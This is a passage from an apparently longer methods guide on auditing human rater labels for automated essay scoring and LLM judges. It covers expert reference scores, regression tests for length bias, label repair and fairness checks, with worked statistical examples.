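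The experts also need to decide how to score cases that the rubric doesn't cover. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, points out that no essay rubric can cover every case, so raters have to fill the gaps themselves. If the rubric doesn't cover essays that drift off topic in the last paragraph, for example, experts and raters will both be guessing, and a difference between their scores will be weak evidence that the raters departed from the rubric.

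An auditor can start looking for shortcuts by asking the raters how they score. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend interviews, surveys and think-aloud sessions, in which raters say what they are thinking as they score. Because raters may not know what influences them, their answers can point to a possible shortcut but can't rule one out.

Timing data can help identify skimming without relying on raters' memories. Someone who scores a 600-word essay in 40 seconds probably skimmed it, since reading it all would take 900 words a minute, several times the normal speed. If raters write "well developed" in their scoring notes on nearly every long essay and hardly any short one, it's worth testing whether length influenced their scores.

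The auditor then records each suspected feature for every essay, such as its word count, its topic, how many seconds the rater spent on it, or the month it was scored. The auditor should settle the list of features before seeing any expert scores. Testing ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the labels are perfect.

### Choosing the essays to rescore

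Auditors can look for individual errors with little effort by rechecking labels that an LLM judge disputes or on which two raters disagreed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a panel of LLMs check four public datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Two of the researchers then rescored 222 examples on which the panel disagreed with the label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the sampled labels, depending on the dataset. When the panel was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong.

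However, the researchers kept every label the panel agreed with. If the original raters and the LLMs made the same mistake, nobody rechecked it, so the true error rates could be higher. The method also made the LLMs look better than a full recheck might have. Corrections could only move a label toward the panel's answer, and afterwards all seven LLMs tested scored higher. Two smaller models trained on the original labels scored lower, and one of them fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Some of that fall probably reflects errors the model had learned, but the one-sided check makes it hard to say how much.

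A random sample avoids this problem because it includes labels that nobody disputes. Suppose a training set has 10,000 essays, a judge disputes 1,000 of the labels, and experts would find 60% of the disputed labels wrong but only 5% of the others. The disputed labels would then contain 600 errors and the rest 450, so an audit of disputed labels alone would miss 43% of the errors.

The two samples also need different weights. If the auditor pools 400 random essays with 100 extra disputed ones, about 20% of the labels in the pool will be wrong, compared with 10.5% in the whole training set. The simplest solution is to estimate patterns from the random sample only and use the disputed sample to find examples of errors.

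### Blind reference scores

Experts who can see the existing label, or a model's suggestion, may accept it without judging for themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which 350 people produced 7,000 labels, some of them after seeing an LLM's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they strongly changed the labels. Testing LLMs against the resulting labels made the LLMs appear more accurate.

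Nahum and colleagues hid both the original label and the LLMs' answer from their two experts, who scored the examples independently and in shuffled order. The experts' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.49 at first and rose to 0.85 after they discussed the examples on which they differed. The first figure was low partly because the examples were selected for being disputed, and many were hard.

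The rise to 0.85 isn't evidence that the final labels are right, because experts who discuss their scores until they agree will reach agreement whether or not the labels are right. One expert may have persuaded the other with a good argument, or may just have been more stubborn. An auditor should keep both sets of scores. The independent scores show how much random error the experts make, and the discussed scores are better for correcting individual labels.

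Written reasons make the discussion easier to check. An expert who gives 2 out of 3 for evidence might write, "Two examples, but the second contradicts the claim." Another expert can read the passage and see whether this is true. A reason like "Feels like a 2" can't be checked, so a shortcut behind it could go unnoticed.

ETS's guidance on exemplars also applies to reference scores. McCaffrey and colleagues advise choosing exemplars that vary in length, vocabulary and approach at each score level, including unusual responses, and recording who set the scores and how they were qualified. If every top-scoring exemplar is long, raters may learn that length earns credit. Experts who helped choose those exemplars are likely to reward length too, so at least some of the auditing experts should come from outside the program.

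*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* uses a test set of 961 French essays, each scored by at least nine raters, compared with two for its main collection. The extra raters make the scores more reliable, but averaging does not remove any tendency the raters share to score longer essays higher.

Where experts struggle to give consistent scores, they could compare pairs of responses instead. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Henkel and Hills (2023) in which comparing pairs raised agreement on short reading-comprehension answers from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy by 13%. But experts who like long answers will still prefer the longer one, as with chatbot replies.

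### Testing for a length effect

Take the earlier worked example, in which every rater gives the score q + 0.5l + e, with a variance of 1 for quality and for length and 0.5 for random error. Suppose the average of two experts' scores is q + u, where u is random error with variance 0.2. Subtracting the reference score from the label gives

label − reference = 0.5l + e − u

Quality cancels out, so a regression of the difference on length estimates the raters' bonus for length, 0.5. The remaining variance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and with n essays the standard error of the estimate is √(0.7/n):

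| Essays in the random sample | Standard error | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 1,600 | 0.021 | 0.06 |

"Usually" here means in four audits out of five, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 400 essays, the estimate would typically fall between 0.42 and 0.58, so the auditor could be confident that raters reward length and would know roughly by how much. If each reading takes ten minutes, two experts would need about 133 hours in total to each read all 400 essays.

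Subtracting the reference score instead of using it as a predictor also avoids the false length effect described earlier, because random error in the reference scores then only widens the margin of uncertainty.

For the same total number of readings, it is better to read more essays than to read each essay more times. If one expert's error variance is 0.4, then 800 essays read once give a standard error of 0.034, compared with 0.042 for 400 essays read twice. But some essays still need two independent readings so that the auditor can estimate how large the experts' errors are.

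The subtraction assumes that raters and experts spread their scores equally widely. Suppose the raters are cautious and give 0.8q + 0.5l + e. The difference then includes −0.2q, and if length and quality correlate at 0.6, as they might in real essays, the estimated length effect drops from 0.5 to 0.38. If two experts have scored the essays independently, the auditor can correct this by regressing the label on length and one expert's score, with the other expert's score as an instrument. In effect, the regression then uses only the part of the first expert's score that agrees with the second's. Differences in raters' severity and drift over time can also distort the comparison if some raters or months had unusually long essays, so the regression should include the rater and the date.

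The serious weakness is that experts may share the raters' habit. If the experts give a bonus of 0.3 for length, the difference contains only 0.5l − 0.3l, so the estimate will be about 0.2. With 400 essays, the auditor would still detect the effect but would think it less than half its real size. With 100 essays, the auditor would miss it about a third of the time. If the experts' bonus were also 0.5, the estimate would be about zero and the labels would appear to have no length bonus.

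A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value, so the experts need to be tested too. For example, an auditor could have them score edited essays that differ in length but not in content, or compare their scores with an outside criterion.

### Repairing the labels

The right repair depends on the cause. If the instructions had raters judge the wrong thing, the whole set needs new labels. Comparing different instructions on random halves of the essays can show whether this happened. If the errors are confined to a few raters or a bad week, relabeling the affected essays may be enough.

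Adjusting the labels is suitable when most raters share a departure and the auditor can measure it. In the example, the developer subtracts 0.5l from every label in the training set, including the thousands that no expert has read. An ideal model's scores would have a correlation with quality of 0.89 if it were trained on the original labels, and almost 1 if it were trained on the adjusted ones. The audit would help even if the experts favored length themselves. If they did, and the developer subtracted only 0.2l as a result, a length bonus of 0.3l would remain, but the correlation would still rise to 0.96.

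Real bonuses may not rise steadily with length. Raters might reward length up to one page and ignore it after that, and a straight-line adjustment would then penalize very long essays unfairly. Plotting the differences against length before choosing the correction would show whether they do.

Reweighting works only if some labels are free of the departure. Suppose half the raters give the bonus of 0.5 and half don't, with essays assigned at random. The average bonus is 0.25, and counting the second group's labels three times as heavily reduces it to 0.125. If every rater gives the bonus, no set of weights will remove it.

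Discarding makes sense for labels that carry little information, such as those a rater entered within seconds. But if raters skimmed mostly long essays, removing those labels leaves the model with few long essays to learn from. Nahum and colleagues compared discarding disputed training labels with reversing them. Both methods improved the trained models by up to 4% when the LLM panel was very confident, and reversing worked better because it kept more data. Making the same changes to randomly chosen labels did not produce this gain. Labels can only be reversed when there are two categories, and both methods make the labels more like the LLMs' answers, including their mistakes.

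### Testing the retrained model

The developer should test the new model on reference essays that were not used to choose the correction, because the old labels would give a misleading result. In the worked example, the ideal model's correlation with a single rater's labels falls from 0.85 to 0.76 after the adjustment, even though the model has improved. Amorim and colleagues saw this in practice when they removed suspect labels from Brazilian essays.

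Running the same regression on the model's scores shows which faults the model inherited and which are new, as padding tests can. If the length effect is 0.5 in the labels and 0.8 in the model's scores, the model probably learned 0.5 from the raters, and the extra 0.3 comes from its features or training, so new labels would not remove it.

This test needs fewer essays because a model's scores don't contain the raters' random error. If the model's errors have a variance of 0.2, then 200 essays give a standard error of about 0.045, nearly as small as the standard error from the label audit with 400 essays.

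### Why group fairness tests miss bias in the labels

Testing programs already check whether a scoring model treats groups of students differently, but usually by comparing its scores with human scores. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend such comparisons for all relevant groups. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes RSMTool, a free program that automates many of these comparisons. For example, it can compare the features of essays that received the same human score but were written by students from different groups.

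Suppose two groups write equally well, but raters score group B 0.3 points too low. One model learns this from the labels, and another somehow avoids it:

| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score the rubric warrants | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Human raters | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Model that learned the bias | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Model without the bias | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The biased model passes the test because it matches the human scores in both groups. The fair model scores group B 0.3 points higher than the raters do. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, this difference is twice the usual limit of 0.15, so the fair model would fail.

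In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained a language model on human scores for about 12,400 American school essays and tested it on another 10,356. Among students with the same human score, the model scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Kwako and Ormerod write that the model could still be fairer than the raters, since no set of scores for these essays is known to be unbiased.

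The differences could arise even if the model added no bias of its own. Human scores contain random error, so a student from a lower-scoring group who gets a high score is slightly more likely to have been lucky than a student from a higher-scoring group with the same score. If the groups' true averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations and the human scores have a reliability of 0.75, a perfect model would show a gap of 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.075 standard deviations, between students with the same human score. That is as large as the gaps Kwako and Ormerod found.

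Reference scores would address both problems. RSMTool lets its users replace the human scores with another standard, and a label auditor can add group membership to the list of suspected features. If a group is small, the auditor needs to sample extra essays from it. When only 40 of 400 sampled essays come from group B, the smallest bias the audit will usually detect is 0.39 points. With 200 essays from each group, it is 0.23 points.

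### Correcting toward the wrong target

A related problem affects statistical corrections that treat human labels as the truth. Suppose a researcher has an LLM mark which television ads tell a story, then estimates whether those ads sell more. The LLM's errors can distort the estimate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses without a proper correction showed effects that weren't there 30–38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Methods such as prediction-powered inference measure the LLM's errors on a small sample with human labels and use them to correct the result for the whole dataset. A similar correction restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels.

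These successes depend on the human labels being right. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines what happens when they aren't. Random error in an explanatory variable weakens its estimated effect, so a study that uses noisy human labels estimates the true effect multiplied by the labels' reliability. A correction based on those labels moves the estimate toward the same weakened value. If the true effect is 1, the human labels have a reliability of 0.6, and the LLM's labels give an estimate of 0.8, the correction will move the estimate from 0.8 to 0.6. Adding human labels of the same quality makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.

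The paper confirmed this in a simulation and then studied 10,489 television ads with 14,164 human annotations. The uncorrected LLM labels sometimes gave estimates closer to the reliability-adjusted value than the human labels did, especially for features on which people disagreed most. The paper's solution is to have a second person label the same ads independently and use one person's labels as an instrumental variable for the other's.

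That works if the two raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose an outcome depends only on essay quality, with an effect of 1, and a researcher estimates the effect from the scores in the worked example. One rater's scores give an estimate of 1/1.75, or 0.57. Using a second rater's scores as an instrument removes the bias from random error and gives 1/1.25, or 0.80. The estimate is still below 1 because both raters give a bonus for length.

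Developers of LLM judges face the same risk. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares ways of correcting judges, one of which uses a small set of "gold-standard" human labels. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models the differences between LLM and human ratings as a function of measured features, much as the audit does, but treats human preference as the target. If raters depart from the rubric by adding 0.5 for length and the judge adds nothing, the model will estimate that the judge undervalues length by 0.5, and correcting the judge will teach it the raters' shortcut.

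### Readers' judgment as the construct

Some researchers would deny that trained readers can share a mistake about writing quality. Gaudeau cites earlier claims that no written standard captures ideal English prose and that there is no objective way to validate a reader's rating. On this view, good writing is whatever competent readers judge to be good, so if they all prefer longer essays, length is part of quality.

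If a test is meant to measure how persuasive ordinary readers find an essay, their reactions are the standard, and the reference scores should come from a representative sample of readers. But a testing program that publishes a rubric has told students and teachers that it will score something more specific. If readers reward length and length isn't in the rubric, the program should either add it or stop rewarding it.

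The readers can also help decide. An auditor could show them, for example, that they score long essays half a point higher than short ones that meet the written criteria equally well. If they defend the bonus, they disagree with the rubric about what the score should measure. If they say they hadn't noticed and would change the scores, the bonus was a mistake by their own standards. The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study changed many of their answers after discussion, which suggests that readers wouldn't always stand by their first judgments.

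### Rubrics that allow several ratings

Sometimes more than one score is correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which a careful rater could reasonably give several answers but has to choose one. The usual method picks the LLM judge that best matches these forced choices. Their method instead has raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 30% worse than those selected by their method.

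Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that later analysis can't recover. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it not toxic. The recorded votes would be the same whether all of the 70% were sure or half of them thought either answer was reasonable, but in the second case 65% of raters would accept "toxic". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, proves that the acceptable answers can't in general be worked out from forced choices unless the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" for comments that could go either way.

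An auditor can ask experts for every score they would accept, as well as the one they prefer. If a label is 3 and the experts prefer 4 but would accept 3, the label doesn't need correcting. This will correctly lower the measured error rate.

The regression is still necessary even if each label is checked individually. Suppose half of all essays could fairly receive either a 3 or a 4, and raters always give the 4 to long essays and the 3 to short ones. Every label is acceptable, but long essays score half a point higher on average than short essays of the same quality. A model will learn that pattern, and no check of individual labels would find it.

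### Disagreement as information

Gaudeau objects to combining raters' scores at all. If three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 3 and 5, both essays average 3, but the second score is much less certain. Gaudeau proposes training models on each rater's scores separately, so the model can also estimate how much raters would disagree. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report results for essays, but it cites a study of hate speech and emotion in which a similar approach did better than training on combined labels.

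Raters may also disagree because the concept they are rating is open to interpretation. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that, for this reason, researchers who code psychological concepts in text don't expect even trained people to agree perfectly. Forcing one answer in such cases makes the labels look more precise than they are.

These are good reasons to keep every rater's score, and doing so makes an audit easier. If raters disagree more about long essays than short ones, some of them may be rewarding length while others aren't, so length is worth testing. The auditor could also run the regression for each rater to see which raters depart from the reference scores. A program could use the model's estimate of disagreement to send essays with uncertain scores to a human reader.

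But that estimate would mislead the program wherever raters share a habit. If three raters all give a long, empty essay a 4, a model trained on their separate scores will predict a 4 with high confidence, and the essay will be among the last that anyone checks.

### Trusting a scorer without explicit construct validity

Developers have traditionally defended their essay-scoring engines by showing that each hand-built feature measures part of the construct. In *Trustworthy Automated Essay Scoring without Explicit Construct Validity* (2018), Patti West-Smith, Stephanie Butler and Elijah Mayfield argue that this approach suits neither modern algorithms, which don't have such features, nor classroom use. They propose a different framework for evaluating these models and apply it to Revision Assistant, a Turnitin product that gives students feedback on their drafts.

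This is reasonable in a classroom, up to a point, because a wrong score on a draft does little harm if the student can revise and the teacher gives the grade. High-stakes exams lack these safeguards. Ferrara and Qunbar (2022) argue in *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores* that scoring engines should be transparent and relevant to the construct, as far as is currently feasible. They acknowledge that many engines can't reach high accuracy without some features that are hard to explain.

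Feedback can also do harm. If a tool gives a higher score each time a student adds a paragraph, the student may learn to pad, especially if the class uses the tool every week. Teachers who also reward length may not notice.

An audit of the labels compares scores with reference scores, so it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works and is as easy to apply to a large neural network as to a weighted sum of ten features. A developer who accepts West-Smith and colleagues' argument about features can still find out whether essays are scored higher for the wrong reasons. For a classroom tool, 100 essays may be enough to rule out a large length effect, while an exam that decides who graduates would justify using 400 or more.
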